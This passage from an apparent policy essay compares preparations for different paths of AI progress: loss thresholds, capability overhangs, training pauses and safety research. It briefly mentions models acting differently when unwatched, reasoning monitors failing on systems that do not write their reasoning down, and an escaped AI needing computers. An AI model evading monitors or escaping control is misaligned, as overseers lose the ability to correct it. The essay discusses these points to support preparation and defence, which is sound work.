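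Two developers' loss figures aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose two equally good models each have a total error of 12 on the same passage. If one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. OpenAI staff answered that developers could easily adjust for this, which is true if both test the same passage. At present each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare only how quickly each company's loss falls.

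Kaplan would rather track several measures, covering general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would have picked up the gains from reasoning models. They could also pick up a new paradigm, because tests of ability don't depend on how a system learned. But the developer would have to run the tests early enough, and in Byrnes's scenario a single training run might take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent before anyone tested it.

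Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, raises a different objection that applies to any limit on finished models. Developers waiting below the limit can keep improving their algorithms. The accumulated progress would create a capability overhang, leading to a sudden jump when somebody breaks the agreement or steals the research. Stein-Perlman prefers limits on computing power or a compulsory delay before companies use new models.

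All these schemes need somebody to enforce them. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Until they do, their proposal is only a plan for a warning system, though a useful one.

### Research that may not outlast today's models

Much safety research studies existing models. Researchers read a model's written reasoning, look for patterns in its parameters, or test whether it behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being watched. If progress comes through scaling or many small improvements, lessons from one model should often apply to the next, and this research is probably the most productive work available. *The Checklist*, an essay about Anthropic's safety plans, says the safety work it describes depends largely on access to the most advanced technology. A laboratory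 that missed a paradigm shift would therefore damage its safety research as well as its business.

Today's methods may not work after such a change. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning don't work on a system that doesn't write its reasoning down, and the research mentioned in earlier sections that assumes a model's parameters stay fixed may not apply if they change. Pachocki expects today's main methods of checking models to get worse even without a new paradigm.

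The alternative is research on questions that assume little about the AI's design, such as how to contain a program nobody understands, or how to give a learning system goals that it keeps as it becomes more capable. Byrnes argues that this research has to happen well before anyone builds the new kind of AI, because there would be too little time afterwards. But researchers can't test their ideas on a system that doesn't exist yet, so they may spend years on the wrong version of the problem.

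Preparing for a new paradigm may still deserve more people than it has. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expected language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. If fewer than 5% of researchers are preparing for a new paradigm, someone who thinks there is only a 20% chance of one could reasonably want more of them to do so, unless research without a system to test is less than about a quarter as productive as research with one.

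Byrnes also warns that if public campaigns attack language models in particular, researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can present their own work as the safe alternative.

### Spending a lead on testing

A developer ahead of its rivals can stop and test its system before developing it further. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The company has also postponed one large pretraining run until January 2027.

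The time available for testing depends on the size of the lead. OpenAI's o1 was ahead for just over three months, which is less time than METR's time horizon takes to double. If scaling is enough to reach superintelligence, several companies will probably be close together, and one that pauses alone to test will soon fall behind. This is why OpenAI wants shared rules. A group that found one decisive idea in secret could have a longer lead, though it might not realise how little time it had before the system became dangerous.

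A pause in training also has the problem that Stein-Perlman describes. At the rates Genewein and colleagues use, effective compute grows about 3.4-fold in six months. If a company stops training for six months but keeps buying computers and improving its methods, its next model could make that jump all at once. The pause is worthwhile if the company uses it to find and fix faults or to develop a better way of testing, but a company that only waits may end up with a larger jump to supervise.

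### What can be left to later AI

People could postpone some problems until AI is good enough to help solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* against postponing them all, although they accept that superintelligence with the right goals could solve many problems better than people can. Some problems will arrive before superintelligence does, and some solutions take a long time or are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit from them. For example, countries and companies may agree now to share power over superintelligence, but whoever controls it later will have much less reason to.

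In one thought experiment about the danger of delay, the past century happens ten times faster while people think at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the government would probably have chosen a very different and riskier course. Institutions can be slower still. The US drug regulator must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

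Their suggestions include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools that help people make decisions together, and removing rules that would needlessly stop governments from using advanced AI. They also suggest learning about the subject now, so that people need less time to catch up when they have to make decisions. Spreading data centres would do little if a gaming graphics card is enough to train a superintelligence, but the other three suggestions don't depend on how much computing power it needs.

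How much of the control problem people can safely leave to later AI depends on whether any later AI will be both capable enough to help and safe to trust. Gradual progress should produce several generations of such AI, and each could help test the next. If one breakthrough leads straight to superintelligence, the only AI available to help beforehand will be language models roughly like today's, so postponing work on control assumes that progress will be gradual.

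### Preparing without knowing which view is right

The ratings below are rough judgements based on these arguments.

| Preparation | No breakthrough | One | Several | Many small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Useful | Little use | Some use | Some use |
| Limit on prediction error | Useful | Little use | Some use | Some use |
| Compulsory incident reports | Useful | Little use | Some use | Very useful |
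| Outside evaluators in large companies | Very useful | Little use | Useful | Very useful |
| Safety research on today's models | Very useful | Little use | Some use | Very useful |
| Safety research that assumes no particular design | Some use | Very useful | Useful | Some use |
| Deciding in advance who can stop a project, and how | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |

The most reliable preparations are those people can finish before any sign appears. A government can decide today which official may order a company to stop a training run, what evidence that official needs, and how the order reaches the people running it. Settling this in advance saves a few weeks of argument, which matters little if the warning period is two years but may be the only reason anyone acts in time if it is a week.

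A new method might leave no trace in data centres or published benchmarks, but the people who built it would know. SB 53 already protects some employees who report dangers. Extending that protection to small groups, whatever their revenue or computing power, would cost little and cover developers that the thresholds miss.

Repairing insecure computer systems is worthwhile too, because an escaped AI would need computers to run on, whether it came from scaling or a new idea. Good repairs would also stop ordinary criminals. They might not stop a superintelligence, but they could give people more time to deal with a weaker AI.
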